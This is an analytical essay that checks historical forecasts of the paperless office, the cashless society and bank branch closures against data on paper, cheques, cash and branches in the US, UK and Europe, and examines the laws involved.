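In their 2002 book *The Myth of the Paperless Office*, Abigail Sellen and Richard Harper asked why people still printed so many documents they already had on a screen. They drew on ethnographic studies, in which researchers observed people at work instead of relying on what they said about it. Sellen and Harper explained the results through *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an object's properties make possible. People can grasp, carry, fold and write on paper.

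*Are We Finally Headed to a Paperless Office?* (Lavenda, 2021) summarises the book as predicting that paper would remain dominant for browsing, reading to make sense of something, and organising ideas and reminding oneself of them. These activities make up much of what office workers do between receiving a document and replying to it. The screens of the time displayed about one page, and marking up documents on them took special skills. In one set of interviews that *Is Paperless Really More?* cites, 63% of people preferred to underline or annotate articles as they read. Readers also liked to spread several documents across a desk while writing.

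Sellen and Harper's best-known finding is that paper use rose 40% at organisations after they adopted e-mail. This fits the mechanism above, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise e-mail caused, because many firms were also growing and buying better printers in those years.

A harsher test came in 1993, when Jay Chiat, head of the advertising agency Chiat/Day, removed his staff's desks and filing cabinets to free them from paper. Employees kept their papers in the boots of their cars and pulled them around the office in toy wagons. If they had printed only out of habit, they would probably have stopped sooner.

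### What changed after 2000

Technical improvements gradually removed the reasons for printing. Lavenda lists larger and sharper screens, faster networks, cloud storage and software that lets several people edit the same file at once. A larger screen can show two documents side by side, and a shared file replaces the printed draft that people passed around for comments. Laptops and tablets made a document as portable as a folder of paper. Nearly all of these improvements came after the forecast deadlines of 1980 and 1990.

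Paper also had a legal role, since a contract or an official form usually needed a signature. Under the US Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, a court can't reject a contract for most commercial transactions solely because it is electronic or has an electronic signature. The Act excludes some documents, including wills and eviction notices. The European Union adopted a directive on electronic signatures in 1999 and later replaced it with a regulation known as eIDAS, which since 2016 has given the most secure kind of electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one in every member state.

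Offices were slow to use this freedom. In 2014 The Conversation reported that offices in Australia and elsewhere still sent out forms as files that people had to print, sign, scan and return, although legal alternatives existed. Staff believed that a signature had to be in ink. The example is anecdotal, but it suggests that the laws removed an obstacle without changing office routines on their own.

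During the 2008 recession, companies examined their paper use to save money and brought in systems that they would keep after the recovery, according to the environmental group's report that Conversable Economist quotes. The pandemic then kept people away from office printers, and Lavenda cites a supplier, Paperwise, whose sales of photocopying paper fell by half.

The Economist preferred a social explanation, that workers who had grown up with e-mail felt less need to print. This change probably helped, but it is too slow to be the main cause of the recent fall. If careers last about forty years, about one worker in forty leaves each year. Even if everyone leaving printed an average amount and every newcomer printed nothing, paper use would drop by about 2.5% a year, while American capacity to make printing and writing paper has been falling by 8%. Some of that 8% is magazine and advertising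 paper, so the comparison is loose, but many existing workers must have changed their habits.

### Scoring the forecast, and the forecasts against it

Giuliano expected paper use to be declining by 1980. Paper use per American office worker began to decline in 2001, 21 years later, and the world's use of graphic paper in 2007, 27 years later. He was wrong about the direction for about a quarter of a century and has been right since. He gave no figure for the decline, so we can't check its size against his forecast. He also expected most records to be electronic by 1990. They surely are by now, but the only firm evidence on timing is that this happened after 1997, at least seven years late.

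The literal paperless office has not arrived. The Conversation cited a report in which only 1% of European businesses had achieved it by 2014, and American mills still make the equivalent of ten sheets a day for each resident. But once American capacity for printing and writing paper began to fall, it halved about every eight years. That annual rate of decline is nearly five times the rate at which banking offices have closed since 2009.

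People who expected paper use to hold up did badly too. In January 2001 Pulp & Paper Canada (2001) reported a study by PaperCom Alliance, a group concerned with the future of paper, which found that electronic communication was helping to increase paper use in "virtually all market sectors". According to The Economist, American office workers began using less paper that same year. Sellen and Harper published their book a year later and hoped they had shown that offices would need paper "for many years to come". Their account of the past was accurate, and world paper use rose for another five years. But by 2014 Sellen had changed her mind about the paperless office, though she would not say when it might arrive. That year The Conversation wrote that the average company's output of paper was growing by 25% a year. At that rate it would double about every three years, but world production of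 graphic paper had been falling for seven years.

The largest error was in the official projections. In 2010 the US Forest Service and FAO both published forecasts of world paper use in 2030. When Johnston (2016) reran the forecast with internet use included, the figure for printing and writing paper was 77 to 87 million tonnes lower, a difference larger than the 73 million tonnes the world produced in 2023. Hujala notes that most models of paper demand had used only national income and the price of paper. Harper told The Christian Science Monitor in 2005 that paper companies had similarly assumed sales would follow economic growth and had never asked why people used paper.

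## What became of the cashless society?

Cheques and cash both declined, but decades later than first predicted, and neither has disappeared. Americans wrote a growing number of cheques for about forty years after engineers first proposed replacing them, then cut back by about 6% a year. Cash use in shops held up for longer, but in Britain it then fell much faster than the banks' own trade body had projected. Forecasts have therefore both overestimated and underestimated the speed of change.

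Forecasters in the 1960s rarely distinguished between the end of cheques and the end of cash. They often used "checkless" and "cashless" interchangeably, and in their "cashless society" people and firms would make every payment electronically. But cheques and cash had different uses and declined at different times, so the forecast for each needs its own score.

### From a cheque problem to a cashless future

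In 1954 a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a report on replacing cheques with electronic messages. The laboratory's engineers reasoned that once the big banks kept their accounts on computers, it would be fairly simple to connect the machines and make most routine payments that way. Batiz-Lazo and colleagues trace the idea from this report to the 1960s, when it became conventional wisdom in the banking industry.

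The engineers were trying to solve a real problem. A paper cheque had to reach the branch that issued it before the payment was final. By 1967, banks were spending about $3.5 billion a year on sorting and transport. They also paid for *float*, the money they advanced to a depositor while waiting to collect from the payer's bank. The United States had about 14,000 banks, so a cheque was more likely to have to travel between banks there than elsewhere. One study estimated the number of cheques at 1.5 billion in 1939, 6.5 billion in 1950 and 13 billion in 1960.

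Several of the people who predicted the end of paper payments had something to sell. Thomas Watson Jr., who ran IBM, told a bankers' conference in 1965 that electronic transactions might virtually eliminate the need for cash "in our lifetime". IBM had recently launched a new line of computers. John Diebold, whose consulting firm built computer networks for banks, called the cashless society "no longer an option but a necessity". George Mitchell, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had no product to sell, but he wanted the central bank to run the electronic system as it ran much of the paper system. He expected cheques to disappear within "the discernable future", which is too vague to test.

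Other forecasters gave dates. In 1966 the American Management Association said that plastic cards and computer terminals would almost entirely replace cheques and cash by 1980. A 1970 book based on the British television series *Tomorrow's World* predicted that the Bank of England would withdraw its notes in 2008.

Dale Reistad, director of automation at the American Bankers Association, was the banker most closely tied to the forecast, and his deadline changed. In 1963 he told a bankers' conference that the country would be checkless by 2000, according to a 2001 paper by two US government economists and a Berkeley professor that Skinner quotes in *The future ain't what it used to be*. By 1967 he thought it "nearly inevitable" that banks would develop a checkless system by 1980, with a drastic reduction in cash soon after.

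A third date comes from a 1967 pamphlet by Glaser, a vice president at a company that wrote software for banks. *Computers and Banking* (Glaser, 1967) opens by telling readers that their pockets might well be empty by 1980. A few paragraphs later, it quotes Reistad as saying that "no one can say exactly when" the change will come, that his best guess for its start is around 1970, and that it "could be a national system by 1985". Reistad was talking about cheques, however, while the 1980 date was for cash.

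Reistad separated capability from adoption. He said more than 750 banks could already handle a checkless system and a single community could go checkless "tomorrow", but that consumers, retailers and most bankers weren't ready. He was too confident about capability. Batiz-Lazo and colleagues point out that no such payment system was in commercial operation, and that no pilot had tested one on more than a trivial scale. In the best-known trial, in Wilmington, Delaware, a shoe-shop clerk put the customer's card into a telephone and keyed in the price. Glaser admitted that nobody had yet worked out what should happen when the account was empty. There was also no reliable way to prove who was holding the card, though researchers were looking into brain waves and body odour.

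### How a wrong forecast shaped what banks built

Batiz-Lazo and colleagues focus more on how the forecast affected the people who believed it than on whether it was right. They call such a shared picture of the future an *imaginaire*. They argue that because trade associations, computer makers and consultants all endorsed the cashless society as inevitable between 1965 and 1970, a bank that ignored it looked backward to its peers, whatever the practical merits. Supporting the new system was also good for an ambitious young manager's career. So banks spent money to prepare. In surveys from the time, at least 70% of bankers said they saw credit cards as the first step towards the cashless society. Meanwhile, Reistad's committee at the bankers' association urged manufacturers to develop terminals for shop counters.

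Believers could treat a failed project as a temporary setback, so failures did little to weaken the forecast. In a 2011 version of their study, Batiz-Lazo and colleagues credit the same vision with supporting the rollout in the 1980s and 1990s of cheap shop terminals that could take a PIN, standard machine-readable cards and the networks behind them. Americans later used this equipment in place of cheques and cash. The forecast had helped to bring about its own partial fulfilment, decades late, and the historians call the result a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

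Their best case study shows a limit to this claim. In 1975 the organisation that became Visa launched Entrée, a debit card that worked wherever its credit card did. It was close to what bankers had been predicting, yet fewer than 1% of Visa's member banks issued it. Many bankers associated the cashless society with instant approval and the end of overdrafts, but Entrée still relied on a signature and a paper slip, and it allowed some overdrafts. Large banks also wanted private networks so they could exclude local rivals or charge them a fee. At least six groups, from the Federal Reserve to the department stores, agreed that paper would vanish but promoted different systems to replace it.

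It is also hard to know what banks would have done without the forecast. Cheques were expensive to process and growing in number, so banks had a reason to automate regardless of what consultants said. The bankers who told a survey that credit cards were a step towards the future may have been justifying a decision they had made for profit. The historians' evidence is stronger on the direction of the investment than on its timing, since belief in the forecast was widespread by 1970 but cheque use kept rising for another 25 years.

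Expecting a checkless society also did not help people predict how payments would move away from cheques. Robert Head, an early promoter of the idea, dismissed bank credit cards in 1966 as "ill-advised retrogressions". In 2024 credit and debit cards accounted for 79% of American noncash payments, a category that covers cards, cheques and transfers between bank accounts.

### Cheques: four decades up, then a steady fall

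No consistent count of American cheques covers the whole period, so the table combines several estimates. The 1960 figure comes from the study quoted by Batiz-Lazo and colleagues, the 1967 figure from Glaser, and the 2015 and 2024 figures from the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*. The 2000 figure is calculated from the same release's data on the total value of noncash payments, cheques' share of that total and the average value of a cheque.

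| Year | Cheques, United States | Change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 13 billion | |
| 1967 | 18 billion | +4.8% |
| 2000 | about 42 billion | +2.6% |
| 2015 | 17.0 billion | −5.9% |
| 2024 | 9.2 billion | −6.6% |

The average for 1967 to 2000 does not show a peak within that period. A 1995 news report preserved by Elon University put the total at about 60 billion a year. That figure is rough and may not match the Federal Reserve's way of counting, but it suggests that the decline began before 2000.

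Every early forecast was wrong by a wide margin. The American Management Association had expected cheques to be almost gone by 1980, but that year *Electronic Funds Transfer* (1980), in the Chicago Fed's journal, reported that their volume was "greater than ever". The latest of Reistad's dates was 2000, when Americans wrote more than twice as many cheques as when he was speaking in 1967, and cheques still made up 59% of noncash payments. If "checkless" means a tenth of the 1967 number, or 1.8 billion, the country would get there in the late 2040s at the pace of the last nine years, nearly seventy years after the 1980 deadline.

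The Chicago Fed's article also made its own forecast, concluding that electronic payment "appears at last to be coming true". That was a reasonable description of the growth of electronic transfers, but cheque use did not begin to fall for about another fifteen years.

The forecast that held up came from Deluxe Corporation, a cheque printer that stood to lose money if it was right. In 1995 Deluxe expected the number of cheques to decline in the next century, and said it was already closing plants and cutting staff. The change it predicted was also much closer than the one Reistad had predicted, and home computers were already on sale.

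Between 2015 and 2024 the number of cheques fell by 46%, but their total value fell by only 6%, from $26.05 trillion to $24.45 trillion. The average cheque grew from $945 in 2000 to $2,653 in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. People stopped writing cheques for groceries sooner than for large bills. In 2024 cheques made up only 4% of noncash payments by number but still 17% by value.

Skinner, a banking commentator, predicts that American banks will stop issuing chequebooks by 2035. At the recent rate of decline, Americans would still be using more than four billion cheques that year, so his forecast will be right only if cheque use falls faster or someone decides to end cheques.

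In December 2009 the Payments Council, the body through which British banks ran the payment system, set 31 October 2018 as the target date for closing the central system that clears cheques, provided there were adequate alternatives by then. Charities, pensioners' groups and members of parliament objected that there were no adequate alternatives. In July 2011 the council withdrew the date and said cheques would continue for as long as customers needed them. Batiz-Lazo and colleagues contrast this with the early 1970s, when consumers had no social media and less access to politicians, and so had little say in how electronic payment would work.

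Unlike Reistad, who was guessing from outside, the Payments Council's members controlled the clearing system and could have shut it down, but they still couldn't keep to the date. British cheque use kept falling after 2011 without a deadline.

The US government has gone further with its own cheques. An executive order of March 2025 required the Treasury to stop issuing paper cheques by the end of that September, as far as the law allowed, with exceptions for people without access to banking or electronic payment and for some emergencies. Most federal payments were already electronic, and the order did not stop anyone else from writing cheques.

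### Cash: a sharp fall, then a floor?

Official surveys of cash use cover different kinds of payments. The American and British figures below include online purchases and bills, where cash is rarely an option, while the European Central Bank's (ECB) figures include only payments at shops and similar places.

| Place | What the share measures | Earlier | Latest | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
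| United States | number of consumer payments | about 33% (2016) | 14% (2025) | −9% |
| United Kingdom | number of all payments | 45% (2015) | 8% (2025) | −16% |
| Euro area | number of payments at the point of sale | 59% (2022) | 52% (2024) | −6% |
| Euro area | value of payments at the point of sale | 42% (2022) | 39% (2024) | −4% |

The American row comes from *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (O'Brien and Phelps, 2026), which reports a Federal Reserve survey in which a sample of people record their payments over three days. The British row comes from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, as reported in STV News' *Cash expected to make up just 4% of payments by 2035*. The euro figures come from the ECB's 2024 study, as summarised in riskcompliance.biz's *Digital payments continue to rise, albeit at a slower pace* (2025).

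The gap in cash use between America and Europe narrows when remote payments are left out of both figures, but it is still large for rich economies with the same technology on offer. On that measure, cash made up about 20% of American payments in 2025, against the euro area's 52%. The ECB found that most euro-area consumers still considered it important to have the option of cash, even as fewer of them preferred to use it. In Sweden, the share of people who had paid cash for their latest shop purchase fell from about four in ten in 2010 to about one in ten in the early 2020s, according to the Riksbank, the country's central bank.

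Cash use in the United States has almost stopped falling. The average consumer made 14 cash payments a month in 2016 and six in 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *Fed Payments Diary* (2026), while credit card payments doubled from eight to 16. Much of that change came with the pandemic, and O'Brien and Phelps describe cash use since then as stable. They think there may be a level below which it won't fall. More than 90% of people said they had no plans to stop using cash, and five out of six cash payments were for less than $25.

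Their data also show that new ways to pay can spread widely without displacing cash. Four out of five Americans had paid for something in cash in the previous 30 days, more than had used a credit card (71%) or a debit card (67%). Only 31% of in-person cash payments came from people who preferred cash. The rest came from people who would rather have paid another way, which suggests that most Americans now use cash as a backup.

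British figures are mixed on whether cash use is levelling off. UK Finance counted 3.9 billion cash payments in 2025, down 9% from 4.3 billion the year before. Asian Trader's *Cash usage decline slows as consumer payment habits evolve*, which covers the same study, reports that the decline appears to be slowing. But LINK, which runs Britain's cash machine network, found that the share of people who had used cash in the past two weeks dropped from 73% in 2024 to 61% in 2026. Occasional users may be giving up cash even if the number of cash payments is falling more slowly.

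People who dismissed the cashless society also misjudged how fast cash use would fall. Around 2012, Batiz-Lazo and colleagues noted that it seemed to be falling by only 2% or 3% a year, and they expected old and new payment methods to coexist for a long time. *Will We Ever Have a Case Free Society?* (Batiz-Lazo, Haigh and Stearns 2012), a magazine article, called the cashless future "a tantalizing prospect rather than a daily reality". Old and new methods still coexist, as expected, but cash's share of American payments then fell by about 9% a year, three or four times the pace observed around 2012, and in Britain it fell faster still.

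### Two forecasts with dates

In 2018 UK Finance projected that cash would fall from 34% of British payments in 2017 to 16% in 2027, a decline of 7.3% a year. Cash fell below 16% in 2021, six years early, and was at 8% in 2025. Its share fell about 16.5% a year, more than twice as fast as projected.

The pandemic explains only part of the error. Cash's share of payments had already fallen by nearly 18% a year for two years, to 23% in 2019. The projection had assumed that the decline would slow, but it didn't. Contactless cards were spreading quickly and replacing cash in the small purchases where it had been most convenient.

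UK Finance now expects cash to make up 4% of payments in 2035, or about two billion transactions. Cash payments would then fall by about 6.5% a year, again much more slowly than in the recent past. The case for a slowdown is better this time, because people who depend on cash make up more of its remaining users. UK Finance estimates that 1.4 million adults mainly use cash for everyday spending, while 19 million use it once a month or less. If cash payments kept falling by 9% a year, as they did in 2025, Britain would have about 1.5 billion in 2035, a quarter fewer than projected.

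The other forecast came from Sweden. Niklas Arvidsson and Jonas Hedman, two academics who study payments, worked with Björn Segendorf of the Riksbank to estimate when Swedish shops would stop gaining from accepting cash. They surveyed retailers about their costs and margins. A shop that takes cash has to count, store and insure it and send it to a bank. Much of that cost remains however few customers pay in cash, while the profit on cash sales shrinks with those sales. The researchers calculated that the cost would equal the profit when cash fell to about 7% of sales. They projected from the decline in cash use that this would happen on 24 March 2023.

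The researchers had estimated when accepting cash would become unprofitable for shops, and newspapers commonly retold this as the day Sweden would go cashless. The date passed and most Swedish shops still took cash. The trend away from cash held up fairly well. About a tenth of purchases were still in cash, and their share of sales by value was probably lower, because cash purchases tend to be small. The weak step was inferring what shops would do from what cash cost them. A shop that stops making money on cash may keep accepting it to avoid turning away a regular customer, or because its competitors still do.

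Deloitte had made much the same mistake about bank branches. The Swedish estimate was far better founded, since it rested on a stated threshold and a survey, and the assumption that failed could be identified exactly.

### Fewer cash payments, more banknotes

People paid with cash less often, but the amount in circulation grew, so judged by the stock of banknotes, the cashless society got further away. The value of dollar currency in circulation rose from about $1.4 trillion in 2015 to about $2.3 trillion in the mid-2020s, and that of euro banknotes rose from about €1.1 trillion to about €1.6 trillion.

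Cash payments can fall while the stock of currency rises if people spend fewer notes and store more of them. A $20 note that changes hands every week counts once in the stock and 52 times a year in payments. A $100 note kept in a drawer also counts once in the stock, but never in payments.

Americans have kept more cash as savings, though on a modest scale. O'Brien and Phelps found that 45% of consumers kept cash somewhere other than a pocket, purse or wallet in 2025. The average amount was $364, more than double the 2016 figure, and over three quarters of its value was in $100 notes. They attribute the increase to precautionary saving after the pandemic. Cash machine withdrawals fell from 5.2 billion in 2015 to 3.4 billion in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve, but the average withdrawal rose from $134 to $210, so the total withdrawn stayed at around $0.7 trillion. After inflation, the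 total fell by about a fifth, much less than cash payments did.

Household savings can't account for most of the currency in circulation. The average consumer carried $69 and stored another $364, or $433 in all. For some 265 million adults, that comes to about $115 billion, or 5% of the total. Some of the rest is in shop tills and bank vaults, and people outside the United States hold a great deal of it as savings in a currency they trust. The survey probably also misses large private hoards, since their owners have reason not to mention them. Until 2022, low interest rates meant that people lost little by holding cash instead of bank deposits.

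Sweden was an exception for a time. The value of its notes and coins in circulation nearly halved in the decade to 2018. Few foreigners save in kronor, so the amount in circulation followed domestic use more closely.

### Cash as a backup, and the laws that protect it

Governments have become more interested in cash as fewer people spend it. Card payments need electricity, telecommunications and working computers at several companies at once. When the power failed across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, card terminals and many cash machines stopped working, but people carrying cash could still buy food from shops that stayed open. In Britain, LINK, which operates the cash machines and so has an interest in the answer, asked in its comment on the *UK Payment Markets Report 2025* what a digital-only system would do in a widespread power cut.

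Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 added the risk of sabotage and war to the reasons for keeping cash. Sweden, which had given up cash more than almost any other country, sent every household a booklet in 2024 on preparing for a crisis or war. It advised people to keep about a week's worth of cash at home, in different denominations. The euro area's central banks also have a formal strategy to keep cash available and accepted, according to the ECB's 2026 survey of companies. Cash is only useful in an emergency if shops still have tills, banks still supply notes and people still have some, so a government can't let the system lapse and restore it when a crisis starts.

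Countries differ on whether shops must take cash. Since October 2024, consumers in Norway have had a clear right to pay cash for purchases up to 20,000 kroner at staffed premises that accept other forms of payment. Denmark also requires shops to accept cash, with exceptions for late hours and unstaffed premises. Sweden long allowed shops to refuse cash if they put up a notice, but its government has since been working on a requirement that sellers of essentials accept it.

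Spanish consumer law gives customers a right to pay in cash, and France can fine a seller who refuses it. The euro area does not yet have a common rule. The European Commission proposed one in June 2023, and Lepecq (2026), who chairs a group that promotes cash, wrote in September 2026 that the European Union was still planning a regulation on mandatory acceptance of cash.

No US federal law requires private shops to accept cash. Massachusetts, New Jersey, Rhode Island, Colorado, New York City, Philadelphia and several other cities do require it, mostly to protect people without bank accounts. British shops may refuse cash, but since 2023 the law has required the big banks to keep enough places where people can withdraw it.

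For now, a general European duty to accept cash would force few businesses to change. Banque de France's *Cash remains most widely accepted payment method in euro area* reports that 92% of euro-area companies with physical premises took cash in 2026, up from 90% in 2024 and more than the 88% that took cards. But the share that accepted payment by phone rose from 36% to 68% over the same two years, and a quarter of companies had taken steps to steer customers towards digital payment. If customers follow, more shops will face the calculation that the Swedish researchers described, and a legal duty would then stop them from refusing cash.

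## How much did regulation matter in Britain and the United States?

Regulation explains part of the gap between the two countries, mostly because old American laws had stopped banks from opening branches where they wanted, and banks opened more branches once those laws ended. Laws that discourage closures have mattered less. Britain had almost no such laws until 2024, yet its banks closed branches slowly for 25 years, then began closing them faster than Deloitte had forecast for the United States in 1995.

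Banks in both countries got cash machines, telephone banking, websites and phone apps at about the same time, so differences in technology can't explain much of the gap. But this comparison covers only two countries, and they differ in other ways besides their laws.

### British forecasts and the British count

In *Case of the vanishing banks*, written in the early 1990s, Thomson expected Britain's "huge branch networks" to disappear as customers ran their accounts by telephone. Barclays and National Westminster (NatWest) were each closing about 100 branches a year, so he concluded that about a third of their networks would go within ten years, which is 4% a year.

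*Death Of The Bank* (Waterhouse, 1999) reported two bolder forecasts in December 1999. Consumer groups expected 4,000 more branch closures in the next five years, and Tim Sweeney, who ran the British Bankers' Association, said that the banks people knew would not exist in ten years, "maybe even five". Both sides had a reason to make the change sound large, since consumer groups were campaigning against closures and Sweeney was defending them.

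The first four rows of the table are branch counts for the major banks and building societies (savings institutions owned by their members) from French, Leyshon and Meek, *The Changing Geography of British Bank and Building Society Branch Networks, 2003-2012*. The last two rows are calculated from a tally by the consumer organisation Which? (2026) of 6,872 closures between January 2015 and June 2026, which it put at 69% of the network.

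| Date | Branches of the major firms | Change per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 17,831 | |
| 1995 | 15,232 | −2.6% |
| 2003 | 12,182 | −2.8% |
| 2012 | 10,348 | −1.8% |
| January 2015 | about 9,960 | (different count) |
| June 2026 | about 3,090 | −9.7% |

Thomson's forecast was fairly accurate. The major banks, excluding building societies, lost a third of their branches between 1989 and 2003, or 2.8% a year. That is slower than he expected, though his figure covered only two banks.

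The consumer groups' forecast was much less accurate. If the major firms had about 13,600 branches in 1999, losing 4,000 in five years meant a fall of 6.7% a year, the same rate as Deloitte's. The actual net loss was about 380 branches a year up to 2003 and 200 a year after that, so fewer than half of the predicted closures happened on time. Retail Banker International, a trade magazine, reported that HSBC closed only 161 British branches, a tenth of its network, in the eight years or so after 1999. The total did not fall to the level the consumer groups predicted until about 2015, ten years late.

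Sweeney's forecast is too vague to score properly. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) took over NatWest soon afterwards, but in 2018 Barclays, Lloyds, NatWest and HSBC still had more than 600 branches each under their own names. By then NatWest had closed four in five of the branches it had in 1981 (Retail Banker International, *RBI 750 retrospective*, 2018). That fits the forecast Skinner remembers making in the last century, that most banks would get rid of 80% of their branches (*Why bank branches still matter*, 2026).

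Closures then sped up, peaking at 867 a year in 2017. French and colleagues had correctly warned of a possible "new wave" soon after 2012, when the rate was at its lowest. Joining the two counts in the table suggests that the 1995 network had halved by about 2018. Deloitte's international arm had forecast a similar halving for retail banking worldwide, but in Britain it came roughly thirteen years later than forecast. The network then more than halved again in the next eight years.

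The Which? figures slightly overstate the net fall because they leave out new branches. MoneyAge's *UK bank branch numbers decline rapidly in five years, figures show* (2025) reports that an official count, which also covers credit unions, fell from 10,410 in 2019 to 6,870 in 2024, or 8% a year. On either measure, British banks closed branches faster than Deloitte's forecast implied, but two decades after it was made.

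### Why American deregulation added branches

In 1974 Larry Mote wrote in a Chicago Fed journal that electronic payments would reduce the need to visit a bank and so make the American debate over branching "academic". Johnson and Rice (2007) quote him in *Assessing a Decade of Interstate Bank Branching* and reply that the debate was still not academic 33 years later.

Small US banks lobbied for generations to keep large banks out of their markets. From 1865, federal officials read the law as limiting a national bank to one location. Congress later let national banks open branches, but only where state law allowed state banks to do the same. Some states allowed each bank only one full-service office.

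States loosened their restrictions on branching before the federal government did. *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation*, by Jayaratne and Strahan, reports that only 14 states allowed banks to branch statewide in 1975, but all but three did by 1990. To operate in another state, a banking company usually still had to own a separately chartered bank there, with its own board and capital. The Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which took full effect in June 1997, let banks merge across state lines and turn the banks they bought into branches.

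States could still hinder outside banks by barring them from opening new branches, buying individual branches, or taking over any local bank less than five years old. Johnson and Rice found that out-of-state branches grew less in states that used some of these powers, which is good evidence that the rules affected what banks did.

Commercial banks had 62 out-of-state branches in 1994 and 24,728 in 2005. Banks created most of these by converting subsidiaries they already owned or had just bought. But they also opened 6,071 new branches across state lines in those years, while the total number of commercial bank branches rose by 15,296.

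Without the 6,071 new branches, the country would have had about 85,300 banking offices in 2005, still 6% more than in 1995 and more than twice what Deloitte expected. Riegle-Neal may therefore account for about half of the decade's growth, but it can't explain why the number of offices didn't halve. This rough estimate could be too high, because some of those branches would have opened anyway through a local subsidiary, or too low, because it leaves out branches that earlier state laws had allowed banks to open.

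A more careful test finds an effect in the same direction. States adopted the Act at different dates between 1994 and 1997, and Dick (2003), in *Nationwide Branching and its Impact on Market Structure, Quality and Bank Performance*, used these differences to separate its effect from each state's existing trend. She found that banks had more branches per square mile after a state let in out-of-state banks. Across American cities, the number of people per branch fell from over 5,000 in 1993 to under 4,600 in 1999. Without the adjustment for trends, average branch density barely changed, so the size of the effect depends on her statistical model.

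Deloitte had listed deregulation among the reasons why branches would close. In the United States it led banks to open more of them, because the old rules had kept banks out of places where they wanted to be. Britain had no such backlog of branches to open, as its four biggest banks already had 11,400 in 1981. A 1986 law let building societies become banks. Many did, and larger banks later bought most of them. Santander's British network, for instance, was formed from three former building societies. Deregulation in Britain led to mergers between firms that often had branches in the same towns.

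### Did the Community Reinvestment Act stop closures?

In the United States, the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 also gives banks a reason to keep some branches. Regulators grade banks on how fairly they lend to poorer customers and neighbourhoods in their service areas. They usually define those areas by where a bank has branches and cash machines that take deposits (National Mortgage News, *CRA rollback leaves banks with certain, if imperfect, status quo*). A bank needs at least a satisfactory grade to merge with another.

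In 1995 Warren Traiger, a New York lawyer who specialised in the Act, told American Banker that Deloitte's forecast made business sense but ignored politics. If business were all that mattered, he said, many of the closures "would have already happened". Frank Woosley of Deloitte replied that he could not recall any action under the Act over a closed branch in the previous four or five years. He thought it protected only a handful of branches in a large network. Robert Skolnick, who monitored bank marketing, thought that banks ran little legal risk if they closed branches sensibly, but that regulators and politicians would stop any plan to leave whole areas.

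Later research supports Traiger on the direction of the effect. In *The Community Reinvestment Act (CRA) and Bank Branching Patterns*, Ding and Reid (2019) found that branches covered by the Act were less likely to close, after controlling for local supply and demand. The effect was stronger for larger banks, in big metropolitan areas and in neighbourhoods that already had few branches.

*Branching Out Inequality*, by Cespedes, Jiang and colleagues, reports the reverse. It compares banks on either side of a threshold in the Act's rules. When non-bank lenders expanded, the banks with more to lose from breaking the rules withdrew more branches from poorer areas. A bank with no branch in an area has no duty to lend there.

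Both findings can be true. The Act discourages a bank from closing a branch in a poor neighbourhood while staying in the wider area, but it also gives the bank a reason to leave the area altogether, especially when other lenders are taking the business. The Act covers only some neighbourhoods, so its effect on the national number of branches was probably small. Bierman, Fraser and colleagues found in *Regulatory Change and the Availability of Banking Facilities in Low-Income Areas* that deregulation in Texas had not increased the supply of banking in poorer districts.

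The 1995 Community Reinvestment Act rules still apply because litigation blocked a replacement that regulators finished in 2023. In July 2026, two of the three federal regulators proposed keeping the basic structure of the 1995 rules but raising the asset thresholds that sort banks by size. Hundreds of banks could move into a different class, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *The 2026 OCC FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026).

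Britain never had an equivalent of the Community Reinvestment Act. French and colleagues found that two thirds of net closures between 1995 and 2012 were in areas where the least affluent third of the population lived. Former manufacturing districts lost 39% of their branches, while suburbs and small towns lost 22%. One would expect this pattern without such a law, but some of the hardest-hit areas were city centres that had started with far more branches per resident than elsewhere.

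### British law protects cash, not banking

For most of this period, British banks were free to close branches. Ministers still described closures as "commercial decisions for banks" in an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banks*. When an MP asked in November 2025 how many branches had closed, the Treasury replied that the government did not hold the data, according to Parallel Parliament. Much of the public debate therefore relies on a consumer organisation's tally.

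The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how banks treat customers, its first powers in this area, covering only the withdrawal and deposit of cash. Which? explains that since 18 September 2024, banks and building societies have had to check whether a community will lack cash services when a branch closes, and to fill any significant gap. They can do so with a cash machine, a Post Office counter or a shared banking hub. The FCA can delay a closure until the replacement is ready, but it can't keep a branch open indefinitely.

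A *banking hub* is a shared office where customers of any big bank can deposit and withdraw money and pay bills at a counter. Staff from individual banks take turns handling harder matters, such as a bereavement or a power of attorney. Cash Access UK, a non-profit that the big banks fund, runs the hubs. Two opened in 2021, two in 2022 and 101 in 2025. By mid-2026 there were 240, and the government wants 350 by the end of this Parliament.

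That is one hub for every 29 closures since 2015. The ratio somewhat understates what hubs provide, because each serves customers of many banks and a town with a hub may have lost four or five branches. But a given bank's representative may come only one day a week. Customers mostly want cash. Each hub averages a little over 150 transactions a day, about half as many as a typical American branch handled in 2013.

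The cash rules seem to have achieved their limited aim of keeping cash services nearby. In July 2026 evidence to a government review, Which? quoted the cash machine network LINK as saying that over 96% of people still lived within the official distance of a cash service, the same share as in 2019, although cash use had halved. No law protected access to branches, and the share of people living within three miles of one run by a larger provider fell from 87% in 2022 to 79.6% in 2025, according to HM Treasury's *Government commits to safeguard face-to-face banking* (2026).

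The contrast suggests that regulation mattered, but a cash machine is much cheaper to keep than a branch, and cash coverage had held up for several years before the law took effect.

### The 2026 review

In May 2026 the government asked Richard Lloyd, a former interim chair of the FCA, to find out whether the loss of face-to-face banking was harming people. His independent review, *Access to Banking Services*, received more than 18,000 public responses and came out on 16 November. It concluded that the harm was "material and recurring" and that voluntary measures would not fix it.

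Lloyd divided essential banking into day-to-day and complex banking. Day-to-day banking means opening and running a current account or, for small businesses and charities, paying in cash, getting change and changing who can sign. Complex banking covers rarer events that need individual help. More than three million adults regularly depend on doing these things in person, or more than four million if occasional users are included.

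Some estimates suggested that around 40% of consumers had lost access to a local in-person service, and that nearly one in five of those could not do the banking they needed. Together, these estimates imply that just under 8% of consumers, or about four million adults, were in this position. This is close to the review's upper figure, though both are rough.

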